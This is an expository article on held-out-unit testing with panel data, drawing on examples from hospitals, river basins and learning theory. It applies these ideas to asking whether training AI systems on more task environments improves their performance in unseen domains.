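# Does training on many different settings improve performance on unseen ones? Held-out-unit tests from panel data applied to AI systems

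## What a held-out-unit test is and which question it answers

A held-out-unit test estimates how well a predictive model will work in a setting that supplied none of its training data. The researcher takes data on many units, such as countries, hospitals, river basins or sets of tasks for an AI system, then fits the model to some units and scores it on the rest. Statisticians call such data a panel, meaning that it contains many observations of each unit, such as a hospital's results for each year.

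Economists, doctors and hydrologists need held-out-unit tests because they often want to use a model in a place where nobody has yet recorded outcomes. Developers of AI systems have a similar problem, because they train a system on a large collection of tasks and then offer it to people whose work is not in the collection. Models are usually scored on a random sample of data held back before training, but such a score is weak evidence that more varied training improves performance in unseen settings like theirs.

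### Three ways to hold out data

The example below covers five hospitals over four years. Each cell stands for one row of data, which contains the share of surgical patients who died at one hospital in one year and predictors such as the patients' average age. Each letter marks the test cells for one of three designs, and the model in that design trains on every cell without that letter.

| Hospital | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
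|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | R | – | L |
| B | – | – | R | L |
| C | R | – | – | L |
| D | – | R | – | L |
| E | W | W | W | L, W |

*R: random rows. L: later year of the same hospitals. W: whole hospital.*

With random rows, the training data include three other years for every hospital in the test set, so the score measures how well the model fills gaps in mostly complete records. Choosing four of the twenty cells at random would remove all four years of one hospital only about once in a thousand draws. The later-year design measures forecasting for hospitals that already have a history. Only the whole-hospital design tests the model on a hospital for which it has no outcomes.

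Medical researchers have sometimes confused the first design with the last by splitting one dataset's patients at random and calling the result external validation. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) objects to this practice. In a large dataset the two parts differ only by chance, so a good score on the second part adds little evidence beyond a good score on the first.

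Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, describe this problem as data leakage, which means training on information that would not be available when the prediction is needed. Splitting rows at random causes two leaks, because the same units appear in both the training and test sets and some training rows come from later years than the test rows. Splitting by year leaves only the first leak. If the split is by unit, only the trend common to all units leaks. For example, if 2023 was a bad year for influenza everywhere, a model can learn that from hospitals A to D and apply it to E.

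One kind of leak can be harmless if the leaked information would be available in practice anyway. Someone who forecasts next year's deaths at hospital B will have hospital B's past records, and someone who fills in a missing hospital's figures will have the other hospitals' figures for the same years. A random split matches neither task. Testing predictions for a new hospital in a future year requires holding out the unit and the period together. Cerqua and colleagues mention this as a stricter option that may leave predictions too poor to be useful.

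They measured the leak over time on 3,058 US counties from 2000 to 2019, with 480 models in all. One task was to forecast which counties' income per head would fall. They scored forecasts by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. Random forests, a standard method that averages many decision trees, had an average AUC of 0.759 when information leaked through same-year predictors or a split that ignored time, and 0.708 when it did not. For the recession year 2009, the figures were 0.692 and 0.442, the latter worse than guessing. This is good evidence that a careless split can hide a complete failure, though the failure here was in predicting a new year, not a new county.

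Some medical studies have measured how much performance drops on new units. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 review, reports that AUC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 when researchers tested intensive-care models of kidney injury on outside patient groups, which only about a third of the studies did. The drop can also be small. In *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka*, a study of 1,782 patients at four hospitals, a mortality model scored 0.769 on its own training data and 0.753 when researchers held each hospital out of training in turn. The drop may be small partly because all four hospitals are in one city.

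### Why a unit's own history matters so much

The gap between known and unknown units has a simple source in the standard panel model:

*y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *θ*′*x*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the outcome for unit *i* in year *t*, *x*ᵢₜ holds the predictors, *θ* holds the slopes common to all units, and *ε*ᵢₜ is noise. The fixed effect *α*ᵢ is an intercept specific to unit *i* that captures the effect of all its lasting characteristics that the predictors miss. For example, hospital B may have an old building, a poor district and one very good surgeon, and its *α* is their net effect on its death rate.

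The estimate of *α*ᵢ is the average, over the unit's own years, of the outcome minus the part that the slopes explain. Pick and Timmermann (2024) point out in *Panel Data Forecasting* that adding units does not improve this estimator. Data from a thousand more hospitals would make the estimate of *θ* more precise but leave *α* for hospital B about as uncertain as before. For a hospital with no rows, there is no average to take. Forecasters call this the "cold-start" problem, and Pick and Timmermann's examples are the first share price of a newly listed company and the number of users of a new app.

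Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that private intercepts vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, that yearly noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, and that we know the slopes exactly. Under the random-row or later-year design, each tested hospital has three training years. The expected squared error is 1 for the noise plus 1/3 for the uncertainty in the intercept, or about 1.33, and the typical miss is about 1.2 points. Under the whole-hospital design, the natural stand-in for E's intercept is the average of the other four. The expected squared error is then

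9 + (9 + 1/4)/4 + 1 ≈ 12.3

and the typical miss is 3.5 points, three times as large, for the same model on the same panel. Extra years of data from A to D would hardly help. They shrink the 1/4 and leave the 9 alone, because the 9 is between-unit variance: variation that comes from differences between units and not from noise within them.

If the intercepts are treated as random draws from a common distribution, the forecast for a new unit is still only the common prediction. In Pick and Timmermann's version, the forecast for a known unit adds a correction to the common prediction. The correction is the sum of that unit's past residuals multiplied by *σ*²_η/(*Tσ*²_η + *σ*²_ε), where *T* is the number of years, *σ*²_η is the variance of the intercepts and *σ*²_ε is the variance of the noise. A new unit has no past residuals, so its correction is zero.

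Machine-learning models without explicit intercepts also have this problem. Cerqua and colleagues note that predictors which stay constant or change slowly can identify a unit. If hospital B is the only one with 412 beds, a decision tree can use the bed count to recognize B and predict its usual death rate. The model then does well on B's missing years, but what it learned about B doesn't help it predict the death rate at hospital E.

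So a prediction for an unseen unit has to rest on what units share. This includes the common slopes, and also measured traits that help to explain the intercepts: if teaching hospitals take harder cases, knowing that E is a teaching hospital narrows the range. But learning what such a trait does takes many units, and no number of rows per unit will substitute. A panel of five hospitals with ten million patients still contains only five values of "teaching hospital or not". (Fitting one model to all units, or pooling, has a price of its own when the slopes differ from unit to unit as well.)

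### Where the practice comes from

Economists who forecast with panels mostly don't use whole-unit tests. *Forecasting with panel data* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2026) compares the main methods on house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas and on 187 components of consumer price inflation. In both cases, the forecasts are for the next period of series already in the panel. In the housing data, pooled estimates gave an average squared error 8% lower than separate estimates for each area. This is useful evidence that other units' data can help forecast a unit with its own history, but weak evidence about a metropolitan area with no history. The evaluation methods in Pick and Timmermann's survey also average errors over later periods of the same units. One exception, which Cerqua and colleagues point to, is 2023 work by Babii and co-authors that cross-validates by sampling units instead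 of rows.

The practice of leaving out whole sites owes more to the study of external validity, which is how well a result holds in settings that were not studied. The psychologist Donald Campbell raised the question in 1957, and Campbell and Stanley gave it the form that textbooks still use in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963). They asked to which populations, settings and measures an effect would generalise, and separated this from internal validity, which is whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment at hand. They thought the question of external validity could never be completely answered. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii observe in *From Local to Global* (2018) that this older literature never stated formally what would make a result carry over.

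Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, did state it and ran the test. Using randomised trials of job-training programmes for welfare recipients in Arkansas, Virginia, San Diego and Baltimore, they predicted the outcomes at each site from the other three. For example, to predict earnings in San Diego's control group, they took the 519 women there who had worked recently and matched each to the most similar control-group woman at the other sites, using twelve characteristics such as schooling and past earnings. They then adjusted for remaining differences, including those in local employment and pay, and compared the predicted average with the actual average.

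The result applies to a new site if two assumptions hold. People with the same measured characteristics must have the same expected outcomes wherever they live, and every kind of person at the new site must also be found at the old ones. Anything constant within a site, such as the state of the local economy, can make both assumptions fail. Hotz and colleagues note that with two other sites, one can fit at most a straight line to the effect of local unemployment.

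Their predictions worked fairly well for women who had worked in the previous year and less well for those who had not. The reason for the failures is less clear. In the working paper of the same title, Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (1999) had attributed them to differences in the services that the programmes offered. By 2005 they thought those differences were too small to matter much at many of the sites. Four sites are probably too few to settle the question. Hotz and colleagues credit Friedlander and Robins (1995) with an earlier use of the same four trials, which built comparison groups from other sites' controls. With more than a hundred country-years of census data on one natural experiment about family size, Dehejia and colleagues could later measure external validity as the error in predicting an effect in a new setting. Using traits of the country and year reduced that error more than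 using traits of individual women.

Medical researchers developed the same design separately, using pooled data from many clinical studies. Royston, Parmar and Sylvester (2004), in *Construction and validation of a prognostic model across several studies*, left out one bladder cancer study at a time, fitted the model to the others and tested it on the omitted study. Debray (2013), in *A framework for developing implementing and evaluating clinical prediction models*, credits them with the framework now called internal-external cross-validation. The unit left out can also be a hospital or a country. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a 2024 guide, describes HIV models built on data from treatment programmes in Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi and tested by leaving out one country at a time.

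In the medical procedure, the researcher must repeat every step of model building without the omitted cluster, as *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* specifies, and then fit the final model to all the data. The scores therefore evaluate the model-building process, and no outside hospital has tested the final model itself. *Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis* suggests that studies on which the model does poorly may warrant exclusion. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is a model for a narrower population. But if the aim is to learn how the model will do at the next hospital, the poor results are the most informative, and dropping them would bias the estimate.

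Hydrologists proposed such tests before either group. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, argued that a test should match the conditions of intended use as closely as possible, and that even complete success is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate. *Technical Note* (2021), by Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues, describes the four levels of his scheme: another period in the same river basin, a neighbouring basin, a period with a contrasting climate, and a neighbouring basin in a contrasting period. The second level is a whole-unit test, and the fourth holds out both the unit and the conditions.

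### From hospitals to AI systems

The same design can be applied to large language models, which developers build in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a very large collection of web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The tasks come from environments, which are programs that set a task, respond to the model's actions and score the result. For example, an environment might give the model a faulty program and award a point if the repaired version passes its tests. Deployment is the release of the system for real use.

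A domain is a setting with its own distribution of inputs and outcomes, such as tax law, hospital scheduling or repairing one kind of software. In the proposed analogy, domains are the units of a panel.

| Panel data | AI system |
|---|---|
| Unit: a country or a hospital | Domain: a task environment, or a family of similar ones |
| Row: one unit in one year | Task item: one task with its score |
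| Fixed effect: a unit's private intercept | What is peculiar to a domain: its difficulty, conventions, tools and scoring rule |
| A later year of a known country | New task items from a domain used in training |
| A new country | A new deployment domain |

If the analogy is sound, a high score on new tasks from environments used in training is like a good forecast for next year at hospital B. The system could still perform poorly in a domain that supplied no training data, and testing for this requires keeping some domains out of training.

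Such a test supports a claim about deployment only if several conditions hold. The test domain must have supplied no data at any stage, including pretraining, for which the developer may not have a full record of the data. The training domains must be substantively separate units, since thirty environments that one team built from one template may carry little more information than one. The domains must have enough in common for training on some to help with others, and the features of a new domain must lie within the range that the training domains cover, much as Hotz and colleagues needed the old sites to include every kind of person found at the new one. The score must capture what users care about, which may include how the system behaves when nobody is scoring it. Finally, the deployment domains must be exchangeable with the test domains, meaning that the next domain is equally likely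 to resemble any of them.

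## Why more training settings should lower error on a new one, and where the gain stops

If new units are exchangeable with the training units, a few lines of algebra show how much each extra training unit should help. They also show how much error remains however many units there are. The simplest version uses a panel model without predictors:

*y*ᵢₜ = *μ* + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢₜ

The number *μ* is the average over all possible units, *u*ᵢ is the lasting difference between unit *i* and that average, and *e*ᵢₜ is the noise in one row. The between-unit variance, *σ*ᵤ², is the variance of *u*ᵢ, and *σ*ₑ² is the variance of the noise. For an AI system, *μ* corresponds roughly to the rules that work in every domain, and *u*ᵢ to how the right answers in one domain differ from those rules.

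### The error on a new unit

A researcher with *T* rows from each of *N* units wants to predict one row from a new unit. With no information about that unit, the natural prediction is the average of all *NT* rows. The new unit differs from *μ* by its own *u*, with variance *σ*ᵤ², and its row contains noise, with variance *σ*ₑ². The training average also misses *μ* slightly, because the *N* unit effects do not quite cancel out (variance *σ*ᵤ²/*N*) and neither do the *NT* noise terms (variance *σ*ₑ²/(*NT*)). These errors are independent, so their variances add up:

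expected squared error = *σ*ᵤ²(1 + 1/*N*) + *σ*ₑ²(1 + 1/(*NT*))

The calculation for hospital E in the previous section was this formula with *σ*ᵤ² = 9, *σ*ₑ² = 1 and four hospitals observed for four years. The table below uses *σ*ᵤ² = 4 and *σ*ₑ² = 9.

| Training data | Total rows | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units, 100 rows each | 500 | 13.82 |
| 5 units, 1,000 rows each | 5,000 | 13.80 |
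| 50 units, 100 rows each | 5,000 | 13.08 |
| Unlimited units | Unlimited | 13 |

Increasing the number of rows tenfold lowers the error by less than 0.02 if the added rows come from the same five units, and by 0.74 if they come from 45 new ones. As with hospitals A to D, more rows from the same few units only measure those units more precisely.

The gain from new units also shrinks quickly. A single unit with 100 rows would give an error of 17.09. Adding four more units would lower the error by 3.27, the next 45 would lower it by 0.74, and all further units together would lower it by 0.08. The gain shrinks this early because the model has only one shared number to learn, and a model with many shared quantities needs more units.

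A new unit usually costs more than a new row. For example, building a task environment takes engineers' time, while generating another task inside it may cost almost nothing. If setting up a new unit costs as much as *c* rows, the best number of rows per unit for a fixed budget is √(*cσ*ₑ²/*σ*ᵤ²). With *c* = 100 and the variances above, the best number is only 15.

The formula assumes the units are independent. Suppose engineers built the 50 units from five templates, ten from each, and 3 of the 4 points of between-unit variance come from differences between templates. The expected squared error on a unit from a new template is then 13.62, closer to the figure for five independent units than for 50.

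Of the 13 points in the floor, nine are noise within units, which no model can predict. The other four come from the new unit's own peculiarities, which a model cannot predict from other units' data unless something observable links the new unit to the old ones.

### Getting below the floor

Measured traits of the units, such as whether a hospital is a teaching hospital, can provide such a link. They explain part of *u*, and only the unexplained part stays in the floor. But the sample size for estimating their coefficients is *N*, no matter how many rows there are.

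The next table shows the expected squared error when the between-unit variance is 4 and traits explain half of it. Each unit has 100 rows, and all quantities follow normal distributions.

| Traits in the model | 10 units | 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.41 | 13.08 |
| 3 traits, which explain half | 12.59 | 11.18 |
| 6 traits, of which 3 are useless | 18.11 | 11.35 |

Three useless traits barely worsen the forecast with 50 units, but with ten units they make it much worse than a forecast that ignores traits. With five units and three useful traits, the expected squared error is infinite, because chance patterns in so few trait values can push the estimated coefficients arbitrarily far from their true values. So a forecast that uses *k* traits needs clearly more than *k* units, and in practice several times as many.

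Pick and Timmermann describe a coarser method for forecasting units without a history. The forecaster sorts the known units into clusters and predicts the new unit from a weighted average of the clusters' forecasts. The spread of units within each cluster indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

A few rows from the new unit itself help much more. Suppose that *μ* is known and the researcher has *m* rows from the new unit. The correction that random-effects forecasts apply to known units then works here too: the best estimate of *u* is the difference between the rows' average and *μ*, multiplied by *mσ*ᵤ²/(*mσ*ᵤ² + *σ*ₑ²). Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate towards zero. The variance of *u* that remains is

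*σ*ᵤ²*σ*ₑ²/(*mσ*ᵤ² + *σ*ₑ²)

With ten rows, the multiplier is 0.82, the remaining variance falls from 4 to 0.73, and the expected squared error falls to 9.73. One row lowers the remaining variance to 2.77. That reduction of 1.23 is larger than the 0.82 a researcher with five units could achieve by adding unlimited new units. The pooled data still help, since a researcher who used only the new rows would have a variance of 9 with one row and 0.9 with ten.

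Developers of AI systems do something similar when they fine-tune a model on a few examples from a customer's domain, or put worked examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The similarity is loose because the formula uses known variances to balance old and new data, and developers don't know those variances. Stopping fine-tuning early works roughly like shrinkage because it keeps the model close to its starting point, while fine-tuning for a long time on ten examples is closer to making an estimate from ten rows alone.

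In both cases the model gets data from the new domain. Its score with five examples in the prompt is therefore evidence of how fast it adapts, and may be much higher than its score in the same domain without them.

### Pooled or separate estimates

So far, units have differed only in their level. When their slopes differ too, pooling fits one set of slopes to all units, while estimating each unit separately leaves few rows for each estimate. Pesaran and colleagues derive the forecast error of both methods for known units. With many units, the average squared error is the noise variance plus *h*/*T* for separate estimates or plus *Δ* for pooled ones, where *h* measures estimation error and *Δ* measures how much the units' coefficients differ.

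More rows per unit shrink *h*/*T* towards zero, but *Δ* does not shrink however many units or rows are added. Pooling is therefore better as long as *T* is below *h*/*Δ*. In the intercept-only example above, *h* is 9 and *Δ* is 4, so pooling is better only with one or two rows per unit. Models with more coefficients have a larger *h*, so pooling remains better at larger values of *T*.

In their simulations with 100 units, pooled forecasts had about 25% less squared error than separate ones when there were 20 periods, the units differed only in their intercepts, and the predictors were one standard deviation from their means. With 100 periods and very different slopes, pooled forecasts had 57% more squared error.

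On real data, pooling improved forecasts on average but made them worse for many units. For 187 consumer price series, pooled forecasts had an average squared error 12% below separate forecasts, but they were more accurate for only 44% of the series and were the worst of eight methods for 40%. For house prices, pooling lowered error by 8% on average but raised it by 16% when the predictors were close to their usual values. In that range, errors in the separately estimated slopes matter little, so pooling helps less.

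Pesaran and colleagues had the best results with methods between the two extremes. One of these, empirical Bayes, shrinks each unit's coefficients towards the average by an amount that depends on how much units seem to differ. It beat separate estimates for 98% of the price series and over 90% of the metropolitan areas, and it was almost never the worst method. This is strong evidence for partial pooling when units have a history. A new unit has no history, so only the pooled forecast is available, and *Δ* becomes part of the floor.

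That part of the floor depends on the new unit's predictors. For coefficients that vary at random between units, Pick and Timmermann give its size as *x*′Ω*x*, where *x* holds the new unit's predictors and Ω is the covariance matrix of the coefficients. Suppose intercepts have a variance of 4, slopes on a single predictor *z* have a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The between-unit part of the error is then 4 + 0.25*z*², which is 4 for a unit with *z* = 0 and 8 for one with *z* = 4. A test on typical units would therefore understate the error on units with unusual predictors.

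### Tasks that share features

The formulas above are exact but apply to simple linear models. Learning theorists study the same question for models that learn complicated rules, but their results are mostly bounds, which hold up to constants and can be far from tight. The units in these results are usually tasks.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) gives an early general treatment. It assumes that tasks, such as recognising different written characters, are drawn at random from one distribution, and that the learner receives *T* examples of each of *N* tasks. The learner uses these examples to select a hypothesis space, the set of rules it will consider for a new task. A good space contains an accurate rule for nearly every task but is small enough that a few examples suffice to find it.

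Baxter proved that a space that works well on the training tasks will probably work well on new ones if the number of tasks, *N*, and the number of examples per task, *T*, are both large enough. When the tasks share features that a neural network has to learn, the sufficient number of tasks is proportional to *b*, a measure of how complex the possible features are. The sufficient number of examples per task is proportional to *a* + *b*/*N*, where *a* is the requirement for a learner that already has the right features. If *a* were 20 and *b* were 1,000, about 1,020 examples would be enough for a single task, while about 30 per task would be enough for 100 tasks. Baxter also cites a 1998 experiment in which a measure of similarity learned from 400 Japanese characters was used successfully to learn 2,600 others.

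Baxter's guarantee covers only the average error over new tasks. If that average is at most 0.05, as many as a quarter of new tasks could still have an error of 0.2 or more. The numbers of tasks and examples per task that it gives as sufficient are also very large. For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the general theorem requires about 130,000 tasks even if the learner has only one hypothesis space to choose from. Far fewer may be enough in practice, so the theorem is better evidence that both numbers matter than a guide to how large they should be.

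Recent work also treats the number of domains and the amount of data in each as separate requirements. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a sample-size condition for each. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) derives how many samples each domain needs, which changes with the number of training domains, but includes no experiments testing this result.

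The number of tasks is a poor measure if the tasks are all alike. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, put variety into the bound itself. They assume that every task applies its own simple function to a shared representation, which is a set of features computed from the raw input. The learner estimates the representation from the training tasks, freezes it, and fits the simple function for a new task to *m* fresh examples. Apart from constants and logarithms, its error exceeds the best possible error by at most

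(1/*ν*)√((*C*_H + *N C*_F)/(*NT*)) + √(*C*_F/*m*)

where *C*_H is the complexity of the representation, *C*_F is the complexity of the task-specific functions, and *ν* is the diversity of the training tasks. Diversity is high if any representation that does well on the training tasks on average must also do well on the hardest new task.

In the linear case, each task is a list of weights on the shared features, and *ν* is zero unless the tasks' weights span all the features. If there are ten features and none of 1,000 training tasks uses the tenth, the training data contain no information about that feature, and the bound gives no guarantee for a new task that depends on it. Ten tasks that each use a different feature would be a better training set than those 1,000.

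A good representation can greatly reduce the number of new examples a learner needs. With 10,000 raw inputs and ten shared features, a learner that has the representation needs roughly a thousandth as many new examples as one without it.

In this bound, unlike in the variance formula, more rows from old tasks help on new ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues contrast it with a 2016 result by Maurer and co-authors, in which the error from learning the representation falls with the number of tasks but not with the rows per task. The main difference is that Tripuraneni and colleagues assume the training tasks cover every feature a new task could need, so more rows improve the estimates of those features. If the training tasks miss some features, only new tasks can supply them. A developer who does not know whether the training domains cover everything therefore still has a reason to add new ones.

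### New domains without new data

The bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues becomes infinite when *m* is zero, so it does not apply to a domain that has supplied no data. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) study that case in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*. Domains are drawn at random from one distribution, and the learner must choose a single rule to use in all of them. The main assumption is that at least one available rule has an acceptable error in every domain, for example at most 30%.

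Their learner picks the rule that minimizes the worst error across the training domains. With *N* training domains, this rule has an unacceptable error on at most about *d*/*N* of new domains, ignoring constants and logarithms, so doubling the number of training domains roughly halves the bound. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for a slightly enlarged family of domains, so no other method could do much better in general.

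The domain shattering dimension, *d*, is the size of the largest set of domains for which the available rules can produce every combination of success and failure. If one rule succeeds in tax law and fails in medicine, another does the reverse, a third succeeds in both and a fourth fails in both, then *d* is at least 2. When all domains are similar enough, *d* is 1. *d* is never much larger than the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a class of rules can fit.

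Under this result, more domains make failures rarer, but they cannot lower the acceptable error below that of the best universal rule.

Ordinary pooled training can pick the wrong rule in this setting. Suppose one rule has an error of 0.3 in every domain, while another has an error of 0 in half of them and 0.5 in the other half. Pooled training selects the second rule because its average error is lower, at 0.25. But if the answers are yes or no, that rule is no better than guessing in half of all new domains. Something similar happened with the price series, where pooling had the lowest average error but was the worst method for many units. Whether a developer should care more about the average or the failures depends on how much harm the failures do. An email-drafting tool that is useless in some offices does little harm, but a diagnostic tool should be useful in every hospital that relies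 on it.

### Features that mislead in a new domain

More training settings can also help a learner discard features that predict the outcome only in some settings. For example, a shadow on a chest X-ray may indicate pneumonia in every hospital. The type of scanner may predict pneumonia in one hospital, because staff there use the portable scanner for the sickest patients, but at another hospital this relation could be absent or reversed.

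*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a method that Arjovsky and co-authors proposed in 2019 for removing misleading features. The method searches for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. In the linear case, it works if there are more training domains than misleading features, and fails otherwise.

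A weighted sum of misleading features looks reliable if its relation to the outcome is the same in every training domain. Each domain adds one equation that the weights must satisfy, so with 100 misleading features, some set of weights satisfies the equations from 100 domains, but generally none satisfies those from 101. When such a sum exists, a classifier that uses it has a lower training error than one that relies only on the sound features. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each domain, so adding rows from the same domains could not solve the problem.

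If the relation between features and inputs is not linear, having a certain number of training domains is no longer enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that ignores the misleading features on almost all training data but depends on them in domains far from the training ones. If those features' relation to the outcome reverses there, the classifier's error rate can exceed 97%. Training domains that roughly cover the possible domains would rule out this classifier, but ordinary pooled training would then do about as well as the special method.

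The construction proves that a classifier can look almost perfect in training and still fail badly elsewhere, though it does not show that training a real network would produce such a classifier. Good scores on many training domains are therefore weak evidence about a domain unlike any of them.

### Which assumptions large neural networks break

Large language models violate most of the conditions behind these results.

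| Assumption | Who makes it | What large models do |
|---|---|---|
| Training and new tasks come at random from one distribution | Baxter; Dwork and colleagues | Developers choose environments that they can build and score |
| All tasks have the same distribution of inputs | Tripuraneni and colleagues | Tax questions and faulty programs have little in common as inputs |
| The representation stays fixed on a new task | Tripuraneni and colleagues | Fine-tuning often changes it |
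| The learner knows which domain each row comes from | Rosenfeld and colleagues | Pretraining text has no clear division into domains |

The bounds are also hard to apply to large networks. They are informative when the data are plentiful relative to the complexity of the possible rules, but a network with billions of parameters can fit almost any set of training answers. If *d* in the bound of Dwork and colleagues were anywhere near the VC dimension of such a network, the bound would guarantee nothing for any feasible number of environments. These theorems leave open whether large networks perform well in new domains, since *d* may be far smaller and training may favour simple rules among the many that fit.

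Pretraining makes it hard to say what *N* is, because a model trained with reinforcement learning in 50 environments has already learned about a vast number of subjects from text. The 50 environments might add little, because the model already has most of the skills that domains share, or they might add a lot by training it to use those skills over long tasks. The curve of error against *N* could look very different if it starts from an untrained model rather than a pretrained one.

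Large models can also adapt to a new unit using information in the prompt, whereas the simple pooled model applies one fixed rule. If the prompt says that a company's financial year starts in April, a language model can adjust its answers. That information works like a measured trait of the new unit and removes part of *u* without any training data from the domain. The floor is then lower than the variation between domains would suggest, but only for peculiarities that the prompt reveals and the model has learned to use, so unwritten conventions still contribute to it.

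The theory therefore supports expecting that new kinds of domain will generally help more than further data from old ones, and that some error will remain. Determining whether 50 environments are enough is beyond the theory and requires measuring how error on unseen environments changes as training environments are added.

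## Choosing the units and splitting them into training and test

Before measuring error on unseen environments, researchers must decide what counts as one environment, which environments are too alike to split between training and test, and how to divide the rest. These decisions can change the measured error more than the choice of model does. The best evidence comes from river-flow prediction, where hydrologists have tested similar models on overlapping sets of US rivers using several kinds of split.

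### What counts as one unit

The unit should be whatever will be new when the system goes into use. Suppose a developer has trained an office assistant on tasks from ten firms, with the same six occupations at each. If the next customer is another firm with these occupations, the unit is the firm, and the test designer should hold out all tasks from one firm. If the developer wants to offer the assistant to a new occupation, the unit is the occupation, and the test designer should hold out one occupation at all ten firms.

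Testing the assistant on a new occupation at a new firm requires excluding more data from training. The ten firms and six occupations form 60 cells. To score the assistant on recruiters at one firm, the designer must also exclude that firm's other five occupations and the recruiters at the other nine firms, because both would give the assistant information it would lack in use. This leaves 45 cells for training and one for the test.

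A data set is the right unit only if the claim is about new data sets. The image benchmark VLCS uses four collections of photographs as its domains, so it measures how well a classifier works on another collection. Terra Incognita, a benchmark of wildlife photographs, uses camera locations. This is closer to a practical question, since a park may well put a camera in a new place. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used both benchmarks in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* and doubted that all such divisions are realistic. They noted that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons instead of relying on a model trained only on photographs. They suggested hospitals and cities as better domains.

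### Units that have to stay together

Two units with different names can contain nearly the same material. Rotated MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, rotates the images by a different angle in each domain. The usual version uses the same 1,000 images in every domain, so a model tested on a digit rotated by 75 degrees has already trained on that digit at 60 degrees. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regarded this as a leak and gave each domain its own images.

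Rivers have the same problem. A gauge measures the flow from its basin, which is all the land that drains to that point. Two gauges on one river measure much of the same water, so training on one and testing on the other is a weak test. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used 5,680 gauges in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, and in one test they kept all gauges in a connected river system on the same side of the split.

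For AI environments, the designer can list what each pair shares, such as a template, a codebase, source documents or a scoring program, and then put linked environments on the same side of the split. If A and B share a template and B and C share documents, all three go into one group. Sixty environments might form only twelve groups, in which case the sample size for judging the strength of the evidence is twelve. Environments don't need to be grouped because of a feature that every deployment domain will also have. If every domain will involve a web browser, for example, a model that learned to use one in training has no unfair advantage on the test.

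### Random holdout on rivers

Hydrologists usually score predictions of daily flow by the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ(*o*ₜ − *p*ₜ)² / Σ(*o*ₜ − *ō*)²

Here *o*ₜ is the observed flow on day *t*, *p*ₜ is the predicted flow, and *ō* is the basin's average observed flow. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the average every day scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. If the flows on four days are 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the predictions are 3, 4, 5 and 8, the squared errors add up to 2, the squared deviations from the average add up to 20, and the NSE is 0.9. *Threefold increase in atmospheric–riverine compound heatwaves under climate change* uses the NSE for daily water temperature and oxygen, and counts 0.5 or more as good.

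Even a score of 0 takes some skill on an unseen basin, because the forecaster has no flow records there and so doesn't know the basin's average. That average corresponds to the private intercept in the panel model.

Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) held out whole basins in *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and whose running memory can represent things like accumulated snow. The network received the weather and fixed traits of each basin. They divided 531 US basins at random into twelve groups and predicted each group with a network trained on the other eleven, about 487 basins.

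The network's median NSE on unseen basins was 0.69. A conventional model, calibrated separately on 15 years of each basin's own records, had a median of 0.64, and the US government's National Water Model had 0.58. This is strong evidence that weather and measured traits can make up for a basin's missing records, at least when the basin is scattered among the training basins. It is weaker evidence that pooling itself helps, because the network was also a more flexible kind of model than the conventional one.

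Random holdout is still common. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) divides 480 stations into two random halves and predicts each half with a model trained on the other. Nearing and colleagues also used random groups of gauges for their main results and reported splits by continent, climate zone and river system as additional tests.

### Holding out regions and clusters

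In *Prediction in ungauged regions with sparse flow duration curves*, Feng, Lawson and Shen (2020) tested a similar network on larger geographic gaps. They first repeated the twelve-group random test and got essentially the same median as Kratzert and colleagues. They then divided the United States into seven connected regions, averaging about 1.26 million square kilometres, and held out each region in turn.

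The median NSE was lower than that of a network trained on earlier years of all the basins, by 0.10 to 0.60 depending on the region and by 0.22 on average. In the Southwest, it fell from 0.74 to 0.17 at best. That region is mostly arid and its rivers depend heavily on groundwater, so the relation between rainfall and flow that the network had learned elsewhere did not hold there. Since the same kind of network had done well under random holdout, the low scores came from the split, not from poor training.

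Giving the networks more information about each basin did not reliably help. In the Southwest, networks that received few or no basin traits did better than the one that received all of them, probably because that network had learned relations between traits and flow that held only in other regions. In the Northwest, a network with five traits scored below 0.3. Averaging the predictions of networks with different inputs avoided the worst failures and gave a median score of 0.568 over all regions.

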